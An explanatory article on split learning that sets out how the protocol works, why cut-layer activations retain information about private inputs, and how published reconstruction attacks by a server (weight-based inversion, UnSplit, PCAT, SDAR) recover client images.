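# Privacy leakage at the cut point of split learning

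## What is split learning, and what does the server see?

Split learning trains one neural network across computers that do not share their data. A client, such as a hospital or a phone, runs the first few layers of the network on its private records, and a server with far more computing power runs the rest. The client sends only the numbers its last layer produces, not the records. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) proposed the method for fields such as medicine and finance, where labelled data are scarce and privacy obligations keep organisations from pooling what they have.

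The client computes those numbers from a private record, so they carry information about it, and whoever runs the server may be able to reconstruct the record from them. How much they can recover depends in part on what each party holds and sends.

### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. The last layer gives a prediction, which a loss function compares with the correct answer, the label. To train the network, a computer calculates the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if each weight or activation rose slightly. It works backwards from the last layer, and each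 layer needs only the gradient passed back from the layer after it. The computer then shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Two computers can therefore each hold some of the layers and train the network together by exchanging the activations and gradients at the boundary between their parts.

A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes of object, has 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) runs such images through the early layers of ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, and gets 64 grids of 8×8 values, or 4,096 numbers. The last layer that the client computes is the cut layer, and these 4,096 numbers are the cut-layer activations. Many papers call them "smashed data", which overstates the destruction, since there are a third more numbers than in the image. Stored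 at the usual four bytes each, they take up about 16 kilobytes, compared with 3 for the raw pixels. A larger message need not reveal more, but the size of this one doesn't force the client to discard any of the image.

### One training step

In vanilla split learning, the client holds the images, the labels and the weights of the layers up to the cut. The server holds the weights of the layers after the cut. One training step with a batch of 64 images goes as follows.

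1. The client runs the images through the client part and gets 64 rows of 4,096 activations.
2. It sends the rows to the server, together with the 64 labels.
3. The server runs the rows through the server part, compares the predictions with the labels and computes the loss.
4. The server works backwards through its own layers and updates their weights. At the cut it arrives at the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, again 4,096 numbers per image, and sends that to the client.
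5. The client carries on backwards through the client part and updates its weights.

The client sends $z = f(x)$ to the server, which computes the prediction $\hat{y} = g(z)$ and the loss $L$, then returns $\partial L/\partial z$. By the chain rule, this gives the same weight updates as training the undivided network on one machine. Consistent with this, a VGG image network in Gupta and Raskar's tests reached 92.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their method and 92.45% without it.

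In U-shaped split learning, the labels stay with the client. The client holds the first and last layers, and the server holds only the middle ones. The server runs the client's activations through the middle layers and sends its output back. The client finishes the prediction, computes the loss and backpropagates through its last layers. The gradient then passes through the server's middle layers and returns to the client's first layers. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) recommended this form for cases where the label itself is sensitive, such as a patient's disease status. It does not protect the image, because the client still sends the server the same 4,096 numbers.

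The difference between the two forms is much bigger for language models. A model that learns to predict the next word uses the text itself, shifted by one position, as its labels, so a client in the vanilla form would send its documents to the server. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) therefore treats the U-shape as essential for these models, although it doubles the traffic.

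Even so, traffic is heavy. Cihangiroglu and colleagues put the total at over 150 gigabytes for five clients training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data. Over those passes, the server receives each image's activations 100 times, each time from a slightly different version of the client part.

With several clients, Gupta and Raskar had them take turns training. Each client first fetches the latest client-part weights from the client that trained before it, either directly or as an encrypted file on a server. Every client therefore ends up with the same weights, and a single client colluding with the server could reveal them. A later hybrid, split federated learning, trains the clients in parallel and periodically averages their client parts. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) note in *Unleashing the Tiger*, an early security analysis of split learning, that a separate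 server has to do the averaging, because otherwise one machine would hold both halves of the network.

### How federated learning differs

Federated learning, which is better known than split learning, also trains on data that stay with the clients. Each client downloads the whole network, trains it for a while on its own data and sends back the change in every weight. A client training a ResNet-18 sends about 11 million numbers whether it has fifty images or fifty thousand, so its update already blends the traces of individual images. The server needs only the sum of the updates, so it can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets it compute the sum without seeing any single client's update.

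In split learning, the server cannot work from a total across images. Its part of the model is nonlinear, so the output for two images' activations added together does not determine the output for either one. The server must process each image separately, so it receives one row of activations per image, in a form it can compute with. Cryptographic methods can let a server compute on data it cannot read, but Cihangiroglu and colleagues say these methods add orders of magnitude of overhead.

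Federated learning has privacy risks too. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak et al., 2025) cites work that reconstructs inputs from shared gradients, and ways around secure aggregation when parties collude. A federated server also knows every weight in the network, whereas a split-learning server lacks the client part. This favours split learning, and *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023), a comparison on five health datasets, reports a lower risk of inversion than in federated learning. The advantage probably lasts only as long as the server cannot obtain or imitate the client part.

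The stronger practical argument for split learning has been that it reduces the client's workload. Vepakomma and colleagues report that when 100 clients train a VGG network on CIFAR-10, each performs 0.15 trillion operations in split learning and 29.4 trillion in federated learning. Which method uses less bandwidth depends on the number of clients. For a ResNet on CIFAR-100, each client exchanged 6 gigabytes in split learning and 3 in federated learning when there were 100 clients, but 1.2 and 2.4 when there were 500.

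### What its proposers claimed

Vepakomma and colleagues wrote that split learning shares neither raw data nor details of the model, which is accurate as a description of the protocol. Their paper measured accuracy, computation and bandwidth, but did not test any attacks.

Gupta and Raskar went further and argued that rebuilding the client's data would be "extremely challenging". They accepted that the server could build a decoder, a function that turns activations back into images, but thought it would first need the client's current weights, which they argued it could not find. If the client part contains a fully connected layer (one in which every output depends on every input) with $N$ outputs, the client could reorder those outputs without changing what the network computes, which gives at least $N!$ equivalent arrangements. With 4,096 outputs and one guess per second, the search would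 take longer than the age of the universe.

The counting is correct, but a server can reconstruct images without knowing the client's exact weights or the exact order of its outputs. It only needs a function that maps the activations to images. The order is the same for every image in a batch, so a trained decoder can learn to account for it. Later attackers built such functions without ever learning the weights. The lemma also does not apply directly to the ResNet-18 example, whose early layers are convolutions (small filters that slide across the image) rather than fully connected layers.

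Researchers still claim that sending activations instead of raw data enhances privacy, even though the argument for this has failed. Naseh, Bozorgchenani and colleagues (2026) make the claim in *Unlocking distributed intelligence*, a survey of split federated learning, and in the next sentence list feature inversion among the method's weaknesses.

### Who uses it

Health care is still the field with the clearest real use. ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, set up a pilot in several health information exchanges, the regional networks that hospitals and clinics use to share patient records. ONC's *An Innovative Program to Expand the Use of HIE Data* presents split learning there as "privacy-preserving". In *Breaking Barriers, Not Privacy*, Elineni, Muir and colleagues (2025) describe three exchanges jointly training a model that diagnoses five conditions from lab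 values, diagnosis codes and clinical notes, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.74. They designed the system against a server that follows the rules, and listed testing it against attacks as future work. Their cut is far narrower than the one in the image example, at about 2 kilobytes per batch. If those are four-byte numbers and the batch is the 32 records their slides mention, each record sends around 16 numbers.

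Much current research concerns language models, for cases where a company with private documents and modest hardware wants to adapt a model with billions of weights. Naseh and colleagues also cover work on connected vehicles, household sensors and satellite images.

A trained model can be split the same way to make predictions, which is called split inference or collaborative inference. The device computes the first layers and sends the activations to the server, which completes the prediction. No gradients are sent, and the weights don't change. iTecSpec's *AI/ML model transfer in 5GS*, a copy of part of the 5G mobile standard, describes network support for this kind of split, with the computationally heavy layers on the network side and the privacy-sensitive ones on the device. A working draft from 3GPP, the body that writes the 5G standards, includes split inference for media services,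 with activations sent either from phone to network or from network to phone.

### What an attacker may know and do

Claims about leakage mean little until it is clear what the attacker has to work with. The most favourable case for the attacker is knowing the client's weights. The server can then search for an image $x'$ that would have produced the activations $z$ it received, by minimising

$$\lVert f(x') - z \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(x'),$$

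where $\Omega$ penalises images that look implausible, for instance because neighbouring pixels jump about, and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts. A server may instead know only the client's architecture, the number and type of its layers. It can then build a network of the same shape, a surrogate client, and train it to behave like the real one. Whether the server has the architecture varies with who set up the system. In Gupta and Raskar's design the server chooses it and sends the first client a description of its layers, while Pasquini and colleagues describe a protocol in which the clients decide and the server is never told.

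The attacker may also have auxiliary data, which are other images of the same kind as the private ones but need not overlap with them. If the client trains on faces, for example, public photographs of faces will do. These images give the attacker a prior over plausible inputs. If the attacker also has the client part of the model, or a good imitation of it, it can compute the images' activations and train a decoder on the resulting pairs. Auxiliary data can help considerably even when the attacker already has the weights. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) attacked a ResNet-18 on a set of small natural images. Using auxiliary data as well as the weights raised the similarity of the reconstructed images from 0.436 to 0.559 on the SSIM scale, which is explained below.

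An attacker with none of these still has the activations, the server's part of the model, the gradients during training and, in vanilla split learning, the labels. In practice, few server operators would know so little. For example, an operator who trains a chest X-ray classifier for a hospital can guess what the inputs look like and download similar images.

What the server can learn depends on how it behaves as well as what it knows. An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) server follows the protocol exactly and studies what it receives. Because training proceeds as normal and the client gets a working model, *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025), a review of attacks, describes passive attackers as harder to detect. A malicious server departs from the protocol. The client updates its weights with whatever gradient arrives, and in the basic protocol it cannot check that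 the gradient came from the agreed loss, so the server can steer the client part towards outputs that are easy to invert. This is not possible in split inference, where the client does not update its weights. Other clients can also mount attacks, but the server receives every client's activations.

### How close is a rebuilt image?

Most studies score a reconstruction against the original with one or more of three measures. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, so zero is a perfect copy. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images. For a window $x$ in the original and the matching window $y$ in the copy it is

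$$\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the image is the average over windows, and 1 means identical. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, feeds both images to a network trained on image recognition and measures how far apart their activations lie, with weightings fitted to people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Here, as with MSE, lower means closer.

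The measures can disagree because they are sensitive to different errors. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an MSE of 0.01, and so does adding random speckle with a standard deviation of 0.1. A viewer would hardly mind the brightening, and SSIM penalizes the speckle much more because it destroys the pattern inside each window. A decoder that cannot determine exactly where an edge falls will lower its expected MSE by averaging the possibilities, which produces a blurred image with a fairly low MSE but a poor LPIPS. A decoder that always draws sharp, realistic faces may do well on LPIPS while putting the eyes in slightly the wrong place, which raises its MSE.

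A score also has to be compared with what a decoder can achieve without any information about the input. Hoefler and colleagues gave their decoder a signal unrelated to the input, so the best it could do was draw a typical image. It still scored an SSIM of 0.142 on the small natural images and 0.214 on a higher-resolution set. A score of 0.2 would therefore indicate some leakage on the first dataset and none on the second.

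A reconstruction can score poorly on all of these measures and still reveal who the person is. Hoefler and colleagues tested this separately by using a face-recognition network to match each reconstruction to a different photograph of the same person. They used only a map of which activations were largest, without their values, and still identified people far more often than chance, even where the fine detail of the face was lost.

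## Why do the activations still contain the input?

In the basic protocol, the client sends its activations without adding noise or encrypting them. The image and the client's weights together determine the 4,096 numbers it sends, which must contain enough information for the server to tell a cat from a lorry. The training loss measures only the quality of the predictions, so it does not rise if the activations also record the colour of the wall behind the cat. Training will therefore remove that information only if the cut layer lacks the capacity to hold it or if keeping it worsens the predictions. Layers near the start of a network usually have enough capacity, and the ResNet-18 cut has more than enough.

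A classifier can be accurate without gradually discarding irrelevant detail, as many researchers believed good classifiers did, so training doesn't necessarily protect the client's data as a side effect. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) describes an image classifier that discards nothing before its final step. Each block splits its numbers into two halves and adds to one half a function of the other, so subtracting the same function undoes the step. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the classifier got 24.7% of the validation images wrong, the same as a standard ResNet-50. It used 181 million weights, against 26 million for ResNet-50, and a version with 29 million got 26.7% wrong, so discarding detail may let a network reach the same accuracy with fewer weights.

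Ordinary classifiers also keep information unrelated to their task. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of 500 people. They then trained a second network to identify the person from the first one's last hidden layer, which has only 64 numbers. It was right 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for always guessing the most common person. They could also infer the race of new faces from a gender classifier trained only on White faces, with 61.95% accuracy against 42.52% for guessing. Identifying a person is easier than reconstructing the photograph, but these results come from the end of the network, after the earlier layers have had the chance to discard detail.

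### What the data-processing inequality says

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z).$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the input $X$ before anyone sees the activations $Z$, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is what remains afterwards. Suppose the client computes $Z_1$ from $X$, the next layer computes $Z_2$ from $Z_1$, and the attacker makes a guess $\hat{X}$ from $Z_2$ alone. The data-processing inequality then gives

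$$I(X;Z_1) \ge I(X;Z_2) \ge I(X;\hat{X}).$$

By the data processing inequality, neither later layers nor the attacker's computations can add information about the image. A layer can still preserve all the information it receives if it is one-to-one, as every step of i-RevNet is except the last. Cihangiroglu and colleagues use the inequality to support a defence that shrinks the activations, but they add that the defence does not eliminate leakage.

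Researchers disagree about whether training removes information in practice. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) argued that networks first fit the labels and then compress, so that $I(X;Z)$ falls. Its evidence came from small networks on a simple two-class task. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) reports that one later study found no compression with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, while another found some compression when the data contained irrelevant detail.

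Part of the difficulty is measuring how much of the input remains. Stored images take a finite number of values, and a wide layer with real-valued outputs will nearly always give two different images different activations. In that case $H(X \mid Z)$ is zero and the activations carry all the information about the input, at almost any cut. To get a measurement that varies, researchers round the activations or add noise to them, so the result depends on the rounding or noise they choose. Geiger's review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), attributes apparent violations of the data-processing inequality to such estimates. Mutual information also doesn't measure how hard it is to recover the input. A cryptographic hash of a photograph carries all of the photograph's information, barring collisions, but nobody can recover the photograph from it without guessing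 candidates and hashing them.

Spiridonov and colleagues therefore tested how much of a layer's input can be recovered from its output, which is closer to what an attacker wants. They fitted a linear decoder to each convolutional layer of nine ImageNet classifiers and measured the share of the variation in the layer's input that it could reproduce. The share was about 1.0 in the first layer, and between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last layer of seven of the nine. At any depth, the decoder recovered nearly everything whenever the layer had more outputs than the number of directions that account for 98% of the variation in its input. The decoder recovered slightly less with trained weights than with random ones in ten of thirteen networks, and slightly more in the other three. Training seems to remove some detail, but the average change was never larger than about 0.1. The low scores are lower bounds,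 because bigger decoders recovered more.

### Two pixels and three units

Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, and the client part has three ReLU units:

- $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) = 1.0$
- $\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) = 0$
- $\max(0,\ x_2 - x_1) = 0.6$

The client sends (1.0, 0, 0.6). A server that knows the weights can tell that $x_1 + x_2 = 1.0$ and $x_2 - x_1 = 0.6$, so $x_2 = (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8$ and $x_1 = 0.2$. The ReLU replaced the second unit's result, $-0.6$, with 0, but the third unit computes the same difference with the opposite sign.

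Now suppose the client has only the first unit and sends 1.0. Every pair of pixels that adds up to 1 fits, including (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and the true input, (0.2, 0.8). Narrow layers usually leave this kind of ambiguity. According to *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026), matching the activations generally defines a class of inputs, not a single one. Only a prior can narrow it down. Given the same activation, an attacker who expects neighbouring pixels to be alike will guess (0.5, 0.5) and be wrong by 0.3 on each, while an attacker whose auxiliary images show that the left pixel is always a quarter as bright as the right will recover (0.2, 0.8) exactly.

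### When is a layer one-to-one?

A function is one-to-one, or injective, if different inputs always give different outputs. The three-unit layer is one-to-one for pixels, which are never negative, but not for all pairs of numbers, because $(-1,-1)$ and $(-2,-2)$ both give three zeros. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) proved in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* that a ReLU layer is one-to-one exactly when, for every input, the weights of the units whose weighted sums are not negative span the whole input space.

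A ReLU layer with $n$ inputs therefore needs at least $2n$ units to be one-to-one. The two-pixel layer reaches that minimum with a fourth unit, $\max(0, -(x_1 + x_2))$. In general, $n$ linearly independent measurements and their negatives are enough. Random weights need more units. For large layers with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution, Xie (2026) proved in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* that there is a sharp threshold in the ratio of outputs to inputs, somewhere between 4 and 7. Below it the layer is almost never one-to-one, and above it the layer almost always is. Numerical work puts the threshold near 6.698.

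The ResNet-18 cut's ratio of 1.33 protects the client much less than these theorems suggest, because they concern the worst input anywhere in the space, including arrays of numbers that no camera would produce. For any one input, a random unit is active about half the time, so a layer with $2.1n$ outputs usually has slightly more than $n$ active units, which is enough to determine the input. Puthawala and colleagues tried this ratio on handwritten digits and found inputs on which the layer failed, but they did so by constructing a point from the layer's weights and moving from the digits towards it. For inputs that are all positive, even $n$ units can be enough, since a layer that copies its input loses nothing.

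At a ratio of 1.33, a single random layer would have about two active units for every three pixels, so many inputs would produce the same activations. But few of those inputs would look like photographs, and the attacker can ignore the rest. The real cut also comes after several trained layers, so the ratio alone doesn't determine how much of the input those layers lose.

A leaky ReLU shrinks negative values instead of deleting them, so it keeps a layer one-to-one whenever the weighted sums before it are. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over many images, also keeps the layer one-to-one once training has fixed those averages. Layer normalisation rescales each input by its own mean and spread, so it loses the overall level and scale.

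### Why one-to-one does not mean easy to invert

If a layer is injective, only one input can produce a given activation, but that input may still be hard to find. For text, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different hidden states, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the remaining difficulty is computing the prompt efficiently.

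Small errors are one obstacle. Suppose the client multiplies the second and third units of the two-pixel layer by 0.001. The layer is still one-to-one for pixels, and the client now sends (1.0, 0, 0.0006). If it rounds to three decimal places, the last number becomes 0.001, the server computes a difference of 1.0 instead of 0.6, and it reconstructs the image as (0, 1). An error of 0.0004 has grown a thousandfold. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, give the general bound. If an error $\delta$ creeps into the activations, the reconstruction $x'$ satisfies

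$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \mathrm{Lip}(F^{-1})\,\lVert \delta \rVert,$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(F^{-1})$ is the most by which the inverse can stretch the gap between two sets of activations. In their own two-number example, each block multiplies one number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Ten blocks shrink any difference by a factor of ten billion, and standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. On paper the network is invertible, but the computer has lost the answer.

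A trained classifier shows a milder form of the problem. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the one-to-one version of i-RevNet responds to small changes in an image of 150,528 numbers. The 1,000 most sensitive directions accounted for 80% of the total squared response, and the top 10,000 for 97%. On average, the network responds about sixty times more weakly to a change outside the top 10,000 than to one in the top 1,000. An attacker who adjusts a trial image until its activations match would get little guidance in those weak directions. But someone who has the weights can run the blocks backwards instead, and that inverse had a relative error of three parts in a million on ImageNet images.

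*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, 2023) reports that in classifiers trained past the point of zero training error, examples of the same class draw together in most hidden layers, and almost all of the reduction in their spread happens in the shallower ones. That is a reason to expect some of this contraction in the client part. The activations for two cat images become more alike early on, so telling them apart takes more precision. Jacobsen and colleagues saw the same effect in i-RevNet, which loses no information about its input, so it shrinks the differences between inputs without necessarily destroying them.

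However, wide early layers have many units that respond to the same detail, so an error in one matters less if others agree. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to the activations of VGG19, an image classifier, and then searched for images that would produce the noisy activations. In the lower and middle layers, the recovered images had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the originals even when the correlation between noisy and original activations fell to about 0.3. They had the network's weights, which a split-learning server usually does not. Still, the experiment suggests that in ordinary networks, inverting the early layers, where clients tend to cut, is not especially sensitive to noise.

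### Three claims to keep apart

Arguments about split learning often run together three different claims:

1. Some information about each input must cross the cut.
2. No ordinary architecture is safe simply because someone has split it.
3. Attacks succeed equally well everywhere.

The data-processing inequality proves claim 1. The client computes $Z$ from the image $X$ alone, so $Z$ can't contain more information about the label $Y$ than about the image: $I(X;Z) \ge I(Y;Z)$. For the server to predict anything from activations it can read, $I(Y;Z)$ must be above zero, so $I(X;Z)$ must be too. But $I(X;Z)$ can still be tiny, since a client that sent only the class would meet this requirement. Telling ten equally common classes apart without error takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits per image, while a raw CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits.

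For claim 2, the argument from the loss function shows that splitting gives no reason to expect safety, but it doesn't prove that every client part leaks. A client that computed everything up to the ten class scores would reveal little of the picture because it would send only ten numbers, but it would also do all the work that split learning was supposed to move to the server. Whether the usual architectures discard enough information at the usual cuts has to be measured, and the measurements above suggest that they don't in the early layers.

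Pasquini and colleagues write that splitting a network achieves little beyond "security through obscurity", because a neural network is a smooth function "naturally predisposed to be functionally inverted". The first claim seems right, since the server's main obstacle is that it does not know the client's part of the network, and it may be able to imitate that part. The reason they give is weaker. A function that returns the same output for every image is perfectly smooth but cannot be inverted. Smoothness helps an attacker search, but the search succeeds only if the activations still differ from one image to another. The width of the cut therefore matters more than smoothness, as does the fact that the loss does not penalize keeping information about the input.

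Nothing in the argument supports claim 3, and direct evidence contradicts it. In *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022) cut a ResNet-18 at three depths and gave the attacker the client's weights. The attack could rebuild images from early cuts when the client added little noise, but it rebuilt none from the latest cut at any noise level. Its prior was little more than a preference for smooth images, but the paper reports similar results for other attacks, including one that learns the distribution of the training data. Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, also list data distribution, model size and overfitting among the factors that affect leakage.

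## How can a server that only watches rebuild the input?

An honest-but-curious server trains the model as agreed, but it also copies the activations and tries to reconstruct the inputs from them. At 16 kilobytes per image, the activations of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images take up only about 0.8 gigabytes per pass through the data. A client can notice a server that sends false gradients but not one that only watches, which is why Cihangiroglu and colleagues call passive reconstruction the main practical threat.

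A server that has the client's weights can search for the input directly, but one without them has to build an imitation of the client's part of the model first. Much of the progress since 2019 has come from better ways of building this imitation.

### Searching with the client's weights

If the client runs the first layers of a published model, anyone can download its weights, including whoever operates the server. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, attacked split inference under that assumption. Their search minimises the objective given earlier, $\lVert f(x') - z \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(x')$, with total variation as the penalty on implausible images. If $r_p$ is the difference in value between pixel $p$ and its right-hand neighbour, and $b_p$ the difference between it and the pixel below, the penalty is

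$$\Omega(x') = \sum_{p} \sqrt{r_p^2 + b_p^2}.$$

Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. It is small for an image made of smooth patches, even if the patches have sharp borders, and large for speckle.

The attacker starts with a uniformly grey image, runs it through the client's part of the model and compares the result with the received activations. It then backpropagates to the pixels to find how each one affects the mismatch, and adjusts them slightly while keeping the weights fixed. He et al. repeated this 500 times for early cuts and 5,000 times, in smaller steps, for late ones.

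On a CIFAR-10 classifier with six convolutional layers, the rebuilt images were nearly perfect copies when the cut came after the first layer, with an SSIM of 0.996. The score fell to 0.694 after the fourth layer and 0.163 after the sixth, where the paper counts anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable. The paper recommends a larger $\lambda$ for late cuts, because the activations then determine less of the image and the penalty has to determine the rest. Total variation is a weak prior, though, because it encodes only that photographs are mostly smooth. It can fill in a patch of sky but not a face.

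An attacker without the weights could do nearly as well by training a decoder, if it could run its own images through the client part. He et al. did this with images from the same distribution as the training data and reached an SSIM of 0.680 with the cut after the fourth layer. A split-learning server cannot do this, because the client part processes only the client's images.

### Guessing the weights as well

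Suppose the server knows only the client's architecture. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *UnSplit*, treated both the image and the weights as unknowns and searched for them together. The server sets up a surrogate client $\tilde f$ with the right layers and random weights $\tilde\theta$, and then alternates between two problems:

$$\min_{\tilde x}\ \mathrm{MSE}\big(\tilde f(\tilde\theta,\tilde x),\,z\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(\tilde x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\tilde\theta}\ \mathrm{MSE}\big(\tilde f(\tilde\theta,\tilde x),\,z\big)$$

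The server adjusts the guessed image $\tilde x$ while holding the weights fixed, then adjusts the weights while holding the image fixed, and repeats until the process settles. Erdoğan and colleagues found that changing both at once often gave poor results. The attack needs no auxiliary data, and it works the same way with several clients as long as they take turns and pass on one set of weights.

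Averaged over six cut positions, the MSE was 0.084 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.149 on Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and 0.083 on CIFAR-10. Each image took one to five minutes to rebuild on a personal computer.

CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a blank image in the dataset's average colour has an MSE of about 0.063. If Erdoğan and colleagues used that scale, as is usual, their reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images had a higher average error than a blank image would.

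The problem is hard partly because it has many exact solutions. If the server halves every pixel and doubles the first layer's weights, the activations stay the same, and the fainter image has a lower smoothness penalty. A photographic negative also fits, apart from effects at the image's edges, if the first layer's weights change sign and its constant terms shift to compensate. The server cannot tell from the activations alone which version is right. A faint or inverted copy still keeps every outline, so the MSE may understate how much a viewer could make out.

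UnSplit copied the client's function better than it rebuilt the client's inputs. On MNIST with a single client layer, the copy reached 97.45% accuracy when combined with the rest of the network, against 98% for the original. The copy was much worse on CIFAR-10, where it reached 58% against 71%.

The method did poorly in later tests on larger networks. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran it against ResNet-20, a small relative of ResNet-18 designed for CIFAR-sized images. They left its reconstructions out of their comparison because the images were "indistinguishable" at every cut. The attack also took 4,200 to 6,900 seconds per training batch.

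### Training a surrogate against the server part

The server's own half of the network is more useful to it than knowing the client's architecture. He et al. used it in 2019, in a version of their attack for a server that could neither see the client's weights nor query the client. They trained a surrogate client on images similar to the training data, passing its output through the real server part and adjusting the surrogate until the predictions were right. They then ran the input search with the surrogate in place of the client part. On CIFAR-10, this gave an SSIM of 0.915 with the cut after the first layer, but only 0.172 with the cut after the fourth. In both cases, the surrogate had the same architecture as the client.

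PCAT, the pseudo-client attack that Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, developed, improves on this by training the surrogate while split learning is still going on. At step $t$ the server updates the surrogate to reduce

$$\ell\big(g_t(\tilde f(x_a)),\, y_a\big),$$

where $g_t$ is the server part as it stands at that step, $x_a$ and $y_a$ are an auxiliary image and its label, and $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss. The whole attack goes like this:

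1. The client sends a batch of activations and labels. The server picks images of its own with the same labels.
2. It runs them through the surrogate and the server part, and computes the loss.
3. It updates the surrogate with the resulting gradient. It updates the server part only with the gradient from the client's real batch, so the joint training is unaffected.
4. Once training is over, it runs its own images through the surrogate and trains a decoder to turn the activations back into images.
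5. It feeds the client's stored activations to the decoder, which gives a rough picture of each private image.
6. It refines each picture by adjusting the pixels until the surrogate's activations match the client's, much as in He and colleagues' search.

A surrogate is more accurate when the server trains it alongside the server part than when it trains it afterwards. Gao and Zhang gave the server ten MNIST images, one per digit. A network trained on those alone was 51.33% accurate. Training a surrogate against the finished server part raised the accuracy to 83.05%, and training it alongside the server part raised it to 90.7%. Skipping the first hundred or so batches, when the server part is still changing erratically, added about another percentage point. They suggest that the successive versions of the server part guide the surrogate. One plausible explanation is that many surrogates would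 work with the final version, but far fewer would work with all the earlier versions in turn.

The server needs images for the same task, between 0.1% and 5% as many as the client has. In one test with a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, the client held the first four convolutional layers and the server had 250 images per class. The copied model was 89.48% accurate, compared with 93.2% for the real one and 74.16% for a model that the server trained by itself. However, in this test and many of the others, Gao and Zhang took the server's images from the client's private training set, which a real server would not normally have. When they used separate images, the copied model did somewhat worse.

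### Why the server part gives the client away

The two parts of the model were trained together, so every weight in the server part is fitted to this client's outputs, even though the server part never processes a raw image and the server cannot read the client's weights from it.

Suppose the client sends two numbers per image, brightness and then the number of edges, and the server part computes three times the first minus twice the second. If a surrogate sent the two in the opposite order, the predictions would be wrong, and the gradient of the loss would push the surrogate towards the client's order. The server part's weights thus contain information about what each position in the client's output stands for. The gradient uses this information to lead the server to an ordering that works, so the server does not have to search through Gupta and Raskar's $N!$ orderings.

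The server's record doesn't fully determine how the client computes its features. If the client sent one number for edges and one for brightness, and the server part added them, a surrogate client could swap the two without changing any prediction. But a decoder trained on that surrogate would mistake edges for brightness. The loss constrains the surrogate only in the features that the server part uses for its task, so it is easier to copy the client well enough to classify images than well enough to reconstruct them.

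Zhu and colleagues trained a surrogate for the client's part of a ResNet-20 against the server part, with no other constraint, until its loss on the server's images was about as low as the real network's loss on the private ones. Their decoder then rebuilt the server's own images very accurately but failed on the client's activations, because the surrogate had learned to produce different activations that worked about as well with the server part.

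They also argue that the server part memorises information about the private images, and that this information passes to the surrogate. This may happen, but the attack does not depend on it. Even if the server part had learned only general facts about cats and lorries, it would still have learned them in terms of this client's activations.

### Making the surrogate's activations look real

Zhu and colleagues' own attack, SDAR, also uses the activations that the client sends. The server never has both the surrogate's output and the client's for the same image, so it can compare the two collections as a whole rather than image by image.

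To do this it trains a discriminator $q_1$, a classifier that estimates the probability that a set of activations came from the real client. The surrogate then has two objectives combined in one loss:

$$\ell\big(g(\tilde f(x_a)),\, y_a\big) \;-\; \lambda_1 \log q_1\big(\tilde f(x_a)\big)$$

The first term is the same as in PCAT. The second falls as the discriminator becomes more likely to classify the surrogate's activations as the client's. The server updates the discriminator and the surrogate alternately, which pushes the surrogate's activations closer to the client's. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce realistic images in the same way.

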